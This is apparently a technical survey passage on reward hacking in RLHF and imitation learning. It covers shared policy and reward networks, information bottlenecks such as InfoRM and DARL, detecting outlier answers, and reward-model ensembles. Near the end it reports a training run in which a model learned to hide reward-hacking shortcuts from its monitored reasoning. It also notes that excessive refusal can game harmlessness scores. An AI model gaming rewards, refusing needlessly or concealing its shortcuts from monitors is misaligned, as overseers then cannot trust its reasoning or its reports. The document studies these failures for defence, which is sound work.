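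The theorem also assumes that no direction in the space of weights is especially good for reward hacking. Under that assumption, the most a small update can gain by hacking grows with the square root of the number of weights it can change. If the head has 1% as many weights as a separate actor, the worst-case gain is about a tenth as large.

The weak point is the assumption that training the reward model will counteract harmful changes to the shared layers. It can do so only if the training examples show the harm and have enough weight to offset the policy's updates.

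### Too few labels for a shared network

Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to train one network with separate heads for the policy and the reward model. They gave up after several attempts. They had at most 60,000 labelled samples for the reward model but two million episodes for the policy, or at least 33 episodes per label.

If every batch contained as many labelled samples as episodes, training would go through the labels about 33 times. With the usual single pass through the labels, the policy would get far more updates than the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues could not keep the shared network good at both tasks without repeating the labels so often that the reward model overfitted. Ibarz and colleagues also report that weight sharing brought no significant improvement in their Atari experiments.

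*Efficient RLHF* (2023) tested whether the policy could share an adapter with the *critic*, a network that predicts how much reward the policy will get. With separate adapters on the same frozen base, training needed only one full model in memory instead of the usual four. Merging the two adapters saved a little more memory and time but gave worse results. This is only indirect evidence about sharing weights with a reward model, because errors in a critic mainly affect how efficiently the policy learns, while errors in a reward model change what it learns to do.

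### Recycling answers that a rule has checked

The shortage of labels disappears when a program can label every answer. SPARK takes advantage of this on problems with known answers:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a rule gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
2. The model trains on these rewards as a policy, with a KL penalty.
3. The system turns the same answers into exercises: decide whether an answer is correct, pick the better of two, or correct a wrong one.
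4. The same weights train on these exercises.

At test time, the model judges its own answer and tries again if it finds a mistake. Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks and on tests of how well the model judges other answers.

| Training | Mathematics | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 |
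| As a policy only | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| As a judge only | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| As both | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the gain of 9.7 points in mathematics over the untrained model. The gain over a model trained only as a policy is 3.6 points, or 2.2 if that model also checks and revises its answers, which raises its average to 56.6. Checking and revising lowered the untrained model's average from 49.1 to 39.9 because that model often misjudged its answers, so the ability to judge is useful at test time.

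With the text-only model Qwen2.5-7B, SPARK averaged 56.6 in mathematics, compared with 51.8 for policy-only training. About two thirds of that gap comes from two small sets of competition problems, on which SPARK solved seven more problems in total.

In SPARK, a fixed rule, not the judge, supplies the policy's reward during training. Liu and colleagues describe a loop in which a more accurate reward leads to better policy updates, but the rule's accuracy doesn't change. The judging exercises can help the policy only through the shared weights. A mistaken judge therefore can't reward bad answers during training, but the results can't show whether a shared judge would stay accurate if the policy trained on its scores.

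### When the shared judge sets the reward

URPO trains the policy on the shared judge's scores. For each open-ended request, the model writes eight answers, scores them together, and uses the scores as rewards. It also learns to judge by training on preference data with known correct rankings. Its reward for judging is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs it puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Four answers form six pairs, so a ranking with five pairs right and one wrong earns $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on preference data and problems with checkable answers, so that it learns to judge before its own scores are used as rewards.

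Lu and colleagues compared URPO with a policy trained on the scores of a separate, frozen judge:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate judge | AlpacaEval, URPO | Mathematics, separate judge | Mathematics, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.24 | 44.84 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.77 | 39.25 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra reasoning training | 36.15 | 41.49 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

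URPO did better than the setup with a separate judge on AlpacaEval with all three models, and in mathematics with two of them. But the judges were also trained differently. The separate judge trained only on preference data and then stayed fixed, while URPO's judge kept learning and its weights also trained on other tasks. A separate judge with the same data and regular updates might have done just as well.

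Scoring its own answers doesn't seem to have made URPO's judge less accurate in general. A version trained on preference data and open-ended requests scored 84.70 on RewardBench, a test of judging, compared with 83.55 for the separate judge. Without preference data, the score fell to 62.39. But RewardBench tests judges on existing answers, and a shared judge may be least reliable on answers it has just written.

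*Soft-SVeRL* describes how a shared verifier can become more lenient towards the model's own answers. To guard against this, the method keeps training the verifier on both examples with trusted labels and the model's latest answers, takes three votes on each checklist item, and adds a penalty against collapse. The gains were small for so many safeguards. After 100 steps, the score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, was 74.77%, up from a baseline of 73.89%. A better balance between the verifier's training and the penalty raised it to 75.56%.

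A judge can also improve along with the policy without sharing its weights. *RL Tango* trained a separate generator and verifier together, and each helped the other improve. When the verifier was frozen, the generator made no progress for the first 20 steps and ended with lower accuracy. This is evidence for updating the judge, but not for merging it with the policy.

### Drift in a model that writes code

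In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro applied SPARK's idea to programming. They trained a single adapter, with about 1% as many weights as the model, on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct. The policy's reward was the share of unit tests its program passed, minus a penalty for errors such as crashes. In one run, they trained the adapter on this reward alone. In the other, they also turned the policy's programs into exercises that taught the same adapter to pick the better of two programs and to repair failing ones.

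Both runs used 311 training problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. Batjargal and Tomuro then tested the models on 100 other MBPP problems and on HumanEval, a separate set of 164. After the fifth iteration, the results were:

| Measure | Starting model | Unit tests only | With recycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| HumanEval, first attempt | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.1% |
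| Held-out MBPP, first attempt | 63.4% | 63.6% | 62.8% |
| Pass rate in training | – | 67.2% | 65.7% |

The KL divergence was about 34 times as large with recycling, even though that run had the stronger KL penalty. Its programs also became shorter. The average number of trained tokens per sequence fell from 185 in the first iteration to 95 in the fifth and 86 in the sixth, while in the other run it stayed near 180. In the sixth iteration, the pass rate in training rose to 69.6%, but the HumanEval score was still only 77.4%.

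Batjargal and Tomuro call this "single-adapter policy drift". They suggest the exercises pull the adapter away from ordinary code, since choosing between two programs takes a single token and repairing one involves a different kind of prompt. Performance on mathematics may drop less because solving, judging and correcting all produce reasoning followed by an answer.

The evidence for drift is much stronger than the evidence for harm. On HumanEval, the gap of 2.6 percentage points is about four problems, and each run used only one random seed. The run with recycling also made more updates, and Batjargal and Tomuro did not give the other run extra updates to match, so some of the drift may come from more training.

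The choice of exercises also limits what the result shows. The adapter's extra training was mostly on repair rather than judgement, because repairing code had 20 times the weight of comparing programs and judging single programs was switched off. When the model had produced no correct program for a problem, the repair exercise used MBPP's own solution as the target. If those solutions are short, training on them could have shortened the model's programs without any conflict between acting and judging. In shorter trials, stronger exercises combined with a weaker KL penalty produced more drift, but these trials all used broadly the same kind of exercises.

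The experiment shows that extra training on shared weights can move a policy far from its starting point without making it better. The reward came from unit tests throughout, so the policy had no learned reward to exploit, and the experiment doesn't show that a policy can corrupt a reward model that shares its weights.

### When to share, and how to find out

Sharing weights is easiest to justify when the policy's reward comes from outside the network, as it does with the answer rule in SPARK. The judge's mistakes then can't become training targets for the policy, and the developer gets a judge to use at test time. Training the network to judge can still harm the policy, so the developer needs to monitor performance on new problems.

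If the shared judge sets the reward, it needs regular outside labels, including some on the policy's latest answers. Without them, the model can learn to reward itself for nonsense, as some of the self-rewarding models did. With only a few thousand human labels, separate networks are safer, and starting both from the same pretrained model still gives the judge strong language ability. If memory is the main constraint, two adapters on one frozen base provide most of the memory savings of full sharing while keeping the policy's updates from altering the judge.

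Batjargal and Tomuro propose trying separate adapters next for code. To settle the question for learned rewards, an experiment would have to compare one adapter with two on the same base model, with the judge's scores training the policy in both cases. Both versions would need the same data, the same number of updates for each job and several random seeds. The single adapter should also be as large as the other two combined, or it might do worse merely because it has fewer weights. Adding a version with two fully separate networks would show whether the frozen base hurts performance.

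The main measure would be the policy's true performance on new problems. The experimenter should also save a set of answers at the start and have the judge score them again after each policy update, before the judge trains further. These scores can change only if the policy and the judge share an adapter, in which case any change comes from the policy's training. Comparing the scores with the correct labels would show whether the judge is getting worse.

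## Limiting what the reward model can see

Developers can also restrict the reward model's input. Suppose the answers that annotators preferred often ended with an offer of further help. A reward model that reads whole answers may learn to score such offers highly, and the policy will then add one to everything it writes. If a filter deletes closing offers before the reward model scores an answer, adding one does not raise the score.

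Suppose the reward model receives only $f(x)$, a reduced version of the behaviour $x$. Whenever $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$, the two behaviours get the same score, so the reward can't train the policy to prefer one to the other. The policy may still pick up a habit that $f$ removes from view, by chance or from pretraining, but the reward can't reinforce it. The drawback is that the reward also can't teach the policy any other difference that $f$ removes, even one that people care about.

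### Removing an input by hand

In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues covered the on-screen score with a black background so that the system could not infer the reward from it. A program usually replaced the human annotator and judged clips by the true score, so a reward model that could see the score might have predicted the program's choices without learning what earns points. Covering the score mainly prevented this leak rather than exploitation by the policy, which can raise the displayed score only by earning points.

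The reward model also did not receive the player's actions as input, so it scored only what appeared on the screen. Adding the actions brought no significant improvement. That makes sense for Atari, where the effect of pressing a button soon becomes visible. Leaving out the actions would matter more in HalfCheetah, where the true reward includes a penalty for large movements.

Removing inputs by hand works only for cues that developers know about and can separate from the rest. They can't, for example, remove an answer's length without changing the answer. Random noise is a cruder alternative. Ibarz and colleagues added it to the reward model's input to reduce overfitting, but it blurs useful details along with misleading ones. With an information bottleneck, the reward model instead learns during training which details to blur.

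### Measuring and charging for information

A bottleneck needs a measure of how much a network keeps from its input. Let $X$ be the input and $Z$ the network's internal representation, a list of numbers from which it calculates the score. Their *mutual information* is

$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}\right],$$

where $p(x,z)$ is how often $x$ and $z$ occur together, and $p(x)\,p(z)$ is how often they would do so if they were unrelated. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

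Suppose the input records only whether an answer opens with a greeting, and half of the answers do. If $Z$ copies the input exactly, each pair of input and $Z$ values that occurs has a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/4 if the two were unrelated. The ratio is 2, so the mutual information is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If $Z$ is wrong 11% of the time, the mutual information falls to about half a bit, and if $Z$ is wrong half the time, it is zero.

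To limit the information, the network adds noise to its representation. For each input, an encoder produces a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, then draws $z$ at random from the bell curve that they define. If $e(z \mid x)$ is the resulting probability of $z$, then $p(x,z) = p(x)\,e(z \mid x)$, and the definition becomes

$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(e(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big].$$

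The information is thus the average KL divergence between the encoding of one input and the mixture $p(z)$ of the encodings of all inputs. This mixture is hard to calculate, so the method replaces it with a fixed distribution $r(z)$, normally a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The replacement can only raise the total:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(e(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big] = I(X;Z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big) \;\geq\; I(X;Z),$$

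because a KL divergence is never negative. If training keeps the left-hand side low, the mutual information must be low too. The network therefore minimises

$$\text{prediction loss} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(e(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big],$$

where $\beta$ is the price of a unit of information.

For a single number $z$, the KL divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. It is zero if every input gets $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, which makes $z$ pure noise. If half of the inputs get $\mu = 1$ and the other half $\mu = -1$, with $\sigma = 1$ for both, the divergence is 0.5 nats, although $z$ carries only about 0.34 nats of information about the input. Reducing $\sigma$ to 0.5 makes the two groups easier to tell apart and raises the divergence to 0.82 nats.

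### A discriminator that cannot be certain

*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) was an early use of this penalty in adversarial training. It addresses the problem of a discriminator that separates the policy from the expert perfectly. A small improvement in the policy then hardly changes the discriminator's output, so the policy gets little guidance on what to do next. This is almost the opposite of the problem where a noisy, weak discriminator stalls a run.

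Instead of fixing $\beta$, Peng and colleagues choose a limit $I_c$ on the information and adjust the price after each step:

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \beta + \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}(e(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z))] - I_c\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size. The penalty weight rises when the representation carries more information than the limit and falls when it carries less.

Half of each training batch comes from the expert and half from the policy, so telling them apart with certainty takes 1 bit of information. Any limit below 1 bit rules that out. With half a bit, the discriminator must be wrong at least 11% of the time on average. Peng and colleagues illustrate the effect with a discriminator that has to separate two bell curves. Without a limit, its output jumps from one class to the other at the boundary and is flat elsewhere. As the limit tightens, the jump becomes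 a gradual slope, which can guide a policy that is still far from the expert.

Adding noise directly to the discriminator's input can also smooth the boundary, but the right amount is hard to find. If the policy and the expert differ greatly, a little noise has almost no effect. The bottleneck adjusts the noise during training and applies it to a compressed representation.

With this bottleneck, simulated humanoids learned acrobatic skills from motion recordings and used raw video to learn movements such as running. Peng and colleagues report much better results than earlier adversarial imitation methods achieved, comparable to those from hand-designed rewards. They also combined the bottleneck with a method that learns reusable rewards, and used those rewards to train policies in new settings.

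The limit restricts how certain the discriminator can be, but not which differences it relies on. If the expert's videos are slightly brighter than the policy's, brightness separates the two using very little information, so a discriminator limited to half a bit might use all of it for brightness.

### What a bottleneck keeps in a preference model

For language models, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a bottleneck in the reward model. They want to stop it from ranking the training answers correctly for the wrong reasons, for instance because the better answers happen to be longer. With $S$ as the internal representation and $Y$ as the recorded ranking, their objective is to maximise

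$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y).$$

The first term rewards information that predicts the ranking. The second penalises whatever else $S$ contains about the answers, once the ranking is known.

In practice, a language model with an extra output layer produces the means and standard deviations, and a small network turns the sampled representation $s$ into a score $g(s)$. For a preferred answer $x^w$ and a rejected answer $x^l$, the loss is

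$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(g(s^w) - g(s^l))}} + \beta\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big(e(s \mid x^w)\,\|\,r(s)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(e(s \mid x^l)\,\|\,r(s)\big)\Big).$$

The KL penalty is less selective than the penalty in the objective, $I(X;S \mid Y)$. Because the encoder receives only the answers, $I(X;S \mid Y)$ equals $I(X;S) - I(S;Y)$, so the objective doesn't penalize information about the ranking. But the KL terms are an upper bound on all of $I(X;S)$, so they penalize useful information too.

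As a result, the network tends to keep a feature only if the improvement in fit is greater than $\beta$ times the information cost. The following example has three features, with made-up values and the assumption that the network keeps each one whole or drops it:

| Feature | Gain in fit | Information cost | Net benefit at $\beta = 0.1$ | Net benefit at $\beta = 0.5$ | Break-even $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
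| Quality of the answer | 0.20 | 0.5 | +0.15 | −0.05 | 0.4 |
| Weak style cue | 0.01 | 0.4 | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.025 |
| Length | 0.10 | 0.2 | +0.08 | 0 | 0.5 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the network drops the style cue and keeps both quality and length. At 0.5 it drops quality too, and the predictive gain from keeping length only equals the information penalty. No value of $\beta$ removes length and keeps quality, because length predicts more of the ranking per unit of information. This is plausible for real answers as well, since a single rough number describes length, whereas quality depends on many details.

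The penalty removes weakly predictive cues, whether they are true or false. This can still be useful, since a large network can find many weak cues and the policy can exploit any one of them. To remove a strong false cue such as length, developers have to change the comparisons so that length no longer predicts the winner, for example by adding pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

### How well InfoRM worked

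Miao and colleagues simulated human judgement with a 7-billion-parameter model. It labelled pairs of answers for reward models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels. With a standard reward model, the learned reward kept rising while the 7-billion-parameter model's score eventually fell, and the reversed labels made this worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without the reversed labels.

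Randomly reversed labels are an easy test for a bottleneck. They are unrelated to any feature of the answers, so a network can fit them only by memorising individual pairs, which takes a lot of information for little gain. A consistent bias among annotators towards long answers would be harder to remove, for the reason given in the example above.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger study of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained on requests for help and on prompts that test whether a model avoids harm. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers, seeing each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM's policy won and lost; the rest were ties. InfoRM's policy was always trained without a KL penalty.

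| Model | Helpfulness, against a standard reward model | Harmlessness, against a standard reward model | Helpfulness, against a standard reward model with KL penalty | Harmlessness, against a standard reward model with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5 / 13.9 | 63.6 / 7.6 | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5 / 20.1 | 69.2 / 6.5 | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5 / 8.6 | 68.6 / 9.5 | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 |
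| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1 / 13.4 | 69.7 / 5.9 | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 |

InfoRM clearly beat the standard reward model when neither had a KL penalty. On harmlessness, though, a standard reward model with the penalty did about as well as InfoRM, and it won more often with Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Miao and colleagues also found that InfoRM's policies got somewhat worse on harmlessness prompts late in training, so the bottleneck had not removed every exploit. Excessive caution is a well-known way to get a high harmlessness score. If annotators often preferred refusals, a tendency to refuse would, much like length, be a strong cue that takes little information to encode.

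The bottleneck made the reward models only slightly more accurate. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points on RewardBench and by 0.4 to 1.2 points on RM-Bench, another test of reward models. On held-out pairs from the training datasets, accuracy was mostly about the same. The policy improved much more, perhaps because training pushes the policy toward the answers on which a reward model is most wrong, and average accuracy on ordinary pairs reflects little of that error.

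All of these reward models were trained before the policy and then kept fixed. The results are therefore evidence about reward hacking, but they do not show how a bottleneck would affect a reward model that keeps training on the policy's answers.

### Unusual answers as a warning sign

InfoRM's representation can also help to detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues encode many answers from the starting model and calculate their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the numbers in the representation vary and how they vary together. They then measure how far a new answer $s$ lies from this group by its *Mahalanobis distance*:

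$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}.$$

This distance accounts for how much the representation normally varies in each direction. Suppose the representation is two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 across the starting model's answers. A difference of 2 in the first number gives a distance of 1, while the same difference in the second gives a distance of 4.

If the starting model's representations follow a bell curve, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed. In the example, this probability is 61% for a distance of 1 and 0.03% for a distance of 4. Miao and colleagues count an answer as an outlier if the probability is below 1%, and track the share of outliers during training. In runs with a standard reward model, this share stayed low at first, then rose sharply as the policy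 began to exploit the reward model.

A test of the link between outliers and reward hacking used GPT-4 to find answers that were overcautious, off-target, or wordy and repetitive. Most of the answers it flagged were outliers in InfoRM's representation. Outliers in a standard reward model's representation were a much less reliable sign of reward hacking. The original InfoRM paper measured the same pattern with a simpler index of how far the policy's answers had moved away from the starting model's.

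The distance can also serve as a penalty on the policy, whose reward becomes $r(x) - \gamma D(s)$, with $\gamma$ setting the strength. On harmlessness, InfoRM with this penalty won 35% to 44% of comparisons with InfoRM alone and lost 16% to 20%. It also did better than InfoRM with a KL penalty, clearly on helpfulness but only slightly on harmlessness. A KL penalty discourages any change in the probability of an answer, whereas the distance penalty lets the policy change its wording as long as the representation stays close to the starting model's.

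An outlier differs from what the starting model writes, but it isn't necessarily bad. A policy that learned to solve problems the starting model couldn't solve might also produce outliers. If the starting model already writes long answers, slightly longer ones might not stand out. With online reward training, the representation would change with each update, so the developer would have to re-encode the starting model's answers before comparing distances.

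### Hiding the next state

InfoRM's penalty applies to all information about the answer. Luo and colleagues designed a more selective penalty for adversarial imitation learning, as part of their method DARL. They want a reward that can train a new policy even if the environment has changed, for example because gravity is stronger. This can fail if the reward depends on the old environment or on the old policy.

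The dependence on the environment comes from *reward shaping*. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, a learned reward may have the form

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi\big(T(s,a)\big) - \Phi(s),$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, and $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a value to each state. The added terms do not change which policy is best in the original environment, because whatever a policy gains by entering a valuable state, it loses again on leaving. The expert's behaviour therefore can't reveal whether a learned reward contains such terms.

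Shaping terms can do harm in a different environment. Suppose a robot can jump onto a ledge, the true reward for jumping is zero, $\gamma$ is 1, and $\Phi$ is 5 on the ledge and 0 on the ground. The learned reward is then 5 for jumping up and −5 for coming down. With stronger gravity, the robot jumps, misses the ledge and lands where it started. But the learned reward depends only on the state and the action, so it is still 5 for each attempt. A new policy can accumulate reward by jumping on the spot.

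One solution is to hide the actions, since a reward that sees only the present state can't work out where an action would lead. This is the approach of AIRL, an earlier method, but it also prevents the reward from depending on actions when the true reward does. DARL keeps the actions and tries to remove only the information that predicts the next state:

1. One encoder processes the state and another processes the action. A single encoder for both could work out the next state internally.
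2. The discriminator receives only $z$, the two encodings side by side.
3. A separate network $q$ learns to predict the next state $s'$ from $z$.
4. The encoders train to help the discriminator, but also to make $q$'s predictions useless.

The penalty on the encoders is $\eta$ times

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(s' \mid z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(\tilde s' \mid z)\big],$$

where $\tilde s'$ is a next state taken at random from another moment. If $q$ considers the real next state ten times as likely as the random one, the difference is 2.3. If $z$ contains nothing about the next state, it is zero. As long as $q$ predicts well enough, this difference is an upper limit on the mutual information between $z$ and the next state.

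The encoders do nothing about the discriminator's forgetting, which makes the reward depend on the policy. For this, DARL saves the discriminator and its encoders every 5 rounds, which gives 100 copies over 500 rounds, and averages their rewards:

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{k=1}^{100} -\log\big(1 - D_k(z_k)\big).$$

Here $D_k$ is high for behaviour that resembles the expert's. A final discriminator that has forgotten a clumsy movement might give it a reward of 1.61 and the expert's movement only 0.69. An early discriminator, trained on clumsy behaviour, might output 0.1 for the clumsy movement and 0.9 for the expert's, which gives rewards of 0.11 and 2.30. Averaged over the two discriminators, the rewards are 0.86 for the clumsy movement and 1.50 for the expert's, so the expert's movement correctly ranks higher.

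### Testing the reward under different gravity

Luo and colleagues learned a reward for each of four simulated robots, using eight expert trajectories per robot, and trained new policies on these rewards under changed gravity. They drew 20 gravity values between 5.3 and 18 (Earth's is about 9.8) and picked one at random for each trajectory. Their main measure, *reward consistency*, is the share of policy updates that make the policy better under both the learned and true rewards, or worse under both. A reward unrelated to the true one would score about 0.5.

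| Task | DARL | Final discriminator of the basic method | The same, trained on all past behaviour | The same, with an input bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The last column shows Luo and colleagues' own version of Peng and colleagues' method, which limits all information about the input. It helped on three tasks but made the reward less consistent on HalfCheetah, and it came close to DARL only on Hopper. AIRL scored between 0.29 and 0.61 when given only states. Compared with a version also given actions, this was much better on Hopper and Walker2d, about the same on Ant and much worse on HalfCheetah.

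New policies trained on DARL's reward did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, and sometimes learned faster. They also did at least as well as the original imitation policy did when Luo and colleagues moved it directly to the new gravity. Training on the other learned rewards did not produce a good policy.

The table doesn't show which part of DARL was responsible, because DARL averaged 100 discriminators while each competing method used only its last. Further experiments separate the effects of averaging and the encoder penalty. In HalfCheetah, averaging without the penalty ($\eta = 0$) produced a reward that could train a new policy under the original gravity, but not under changed gravity. With the penalty in place, saving discriminators less often made the reward worse in both settings. So averaging reduces the reward's dependence on the policy, and the penalty reduces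 its dependence on the environment.

DARL is sensitive to $\eta$. If $\eta$ is too small, the encoders keep information about the next state, and if it is too large, they discard what the discriminator needs. Some conflict is unavoidable because a robot's next position is close to its present one, so an encoder can't remove every trace of the next position without losing much of the present one. Luo and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.0003 for Hopper and Walker2d, 0.01 for HalfCheetah and 1 for Ant, so the largest value is more than 3,000 times the smallest. Without a true reward to check against, a developer would find it hard to choose the right value.

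Under the original gravity, new policies reached the expert's performance in every task except Hopper, where the reward worked better without the penalty. When Luo and colleagues also varied the damping in the robot's joints, new policies for Ant did much worse than the original imitation policy did without any retraining. They suggest that the encoders worked poorly because Ant has the most state and action variables of the four robots.

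### When the missing input matters

Restricting the input can also remove what the reward model needs to recognise good behaviour, for example in tasks with several policies. *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (Jeon, Barde and colleagues, 2020) examines a game with a speaker and a listener. The speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target but can't move. The listener can move but relies on the speaker's message to find the target. Each has its own discriminator, which compares it with an expert in the same role.

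If each discriminator receives only its player's observations, and not the player's actions, the speaker can't learn which messages to send. The speaker observes the same target throughout an episode, whatever message it sends, so its discriminator receives the same input for a helpful message as for a useless one. The listener then receives meaningless messages and also does badly, although nothing is wrong with its own discriminator.

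A single discriminator that sees both players' observations avoids this problem, because the message becomes part of what the listener observes next. But in a larger game with 8 to 16 players, discriminators that saw everyone's observations learned far more slowly than separate ones that saw each player's own observations and actions. Seeing everyone's observations also seems to make overfitting easier. In the smaller games, discriminators with this wider view gave rewards that trained new policies better if they had learned from stored past behaviour. Jeon and colleagues think that, without the stored behaviour, these discriminators can easily overfit to the policies' latest behaviour.

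Before hiding an input, a developer can look for pairs of good and bad behaviour that would become identical without it. This check is quick in the speaker's case. Showing each discriminator its own player's actions worked best there, and it adds much less input than showing it everything.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to check for cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

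*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% figure refers to how often words related to reward hacking appeared in the reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 shortcuts at the start of training became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention increased from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The wording therefore changed much more than the behaviour, and someone counting suspicious words would have thought the penalty was working.

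In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the idea that the penalty trained the model to stop mentioning them, although the comparison includes only two runs.

The incident shows why hiding a cue from the reward can be safer than penalising it. The model's mentions of shortcuts had been a reliable sign of what it was doing, and the penalty made them less reliable without stopping the shortcuts. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The drawback is that the reward then has to detect shortcuts from the solutions alone. Developers can still read the reasoning to find problems, but if they then penalise those problems in training, the model may again learn to hide its shortcuts.

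## Using several reward models

A single reward model's score doesn't show whether any training data support it. To get a better idea of which scores to trust, developers can train several reward models for the same job (an *ensemble*) and compare their scores.

### What disagreement reveals

Every member of an ensemble trains to fit the comparisons, so the members tend to agree on behaviour that the comparisons cover. Their scores can differ widely on other behaviour because the members start from different random weights and train on the data in different orders. For example, learned rewards A, B and C for the running robot agreed on walking and running, but B gave rolling over a 3 and the other two gave it −1. A developer who had trained only B would have had no reason to doubt that score.

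Real reward models also score the same answer differently. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, and the models' scores for one correct answer about who created Superman varied widely.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of each of three sizes for each of three tasks. On held-out comparisons, models of the same size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But in the summarisation task, they agreed less and less on how to rank a policy's summaries as the policy trained on one of the reward models, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

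### Three ways to combine the scores

A policy needs a single reward, so the developer has to combine the members' scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules. For $k$ reward models with scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the rules are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(r_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

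The third rule subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Suppose a policy can give either a sound answer or one that exploits a flaw in the first of five reward models:

| | Sound answer | Exploiting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 3.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Mean less 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | 0.79 |

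The mean still ranks the exploiting answer first, because one score of 3.0 outweighs four low ones. But it weakens the incentive, since the exploiting answer leads by 2.0 points under the first model alone and by only 0.2 under the mean. The minimum ranks the sound answer first, and the variance rule does too, but only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.25. At 0.1, the exploiting answer still scores higher, at 1.12 to 1.00.

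Taking the minimum of the reward models' scores gives a bad answer a low score as long as one model scores it correctly. But one model's error can also give a low score to a good answer, such as an unusual solution that the other four score correctly.

Now suppose all five models have the same flaw and score the exploiting answer 3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9 and 3.2. The mean is 3.00, the minimum is 2.80 and the variance rule gives 2.99, so every rule ranks it far above the sound answer. The variance is only 0.02, which makes the high score look trustworthy.

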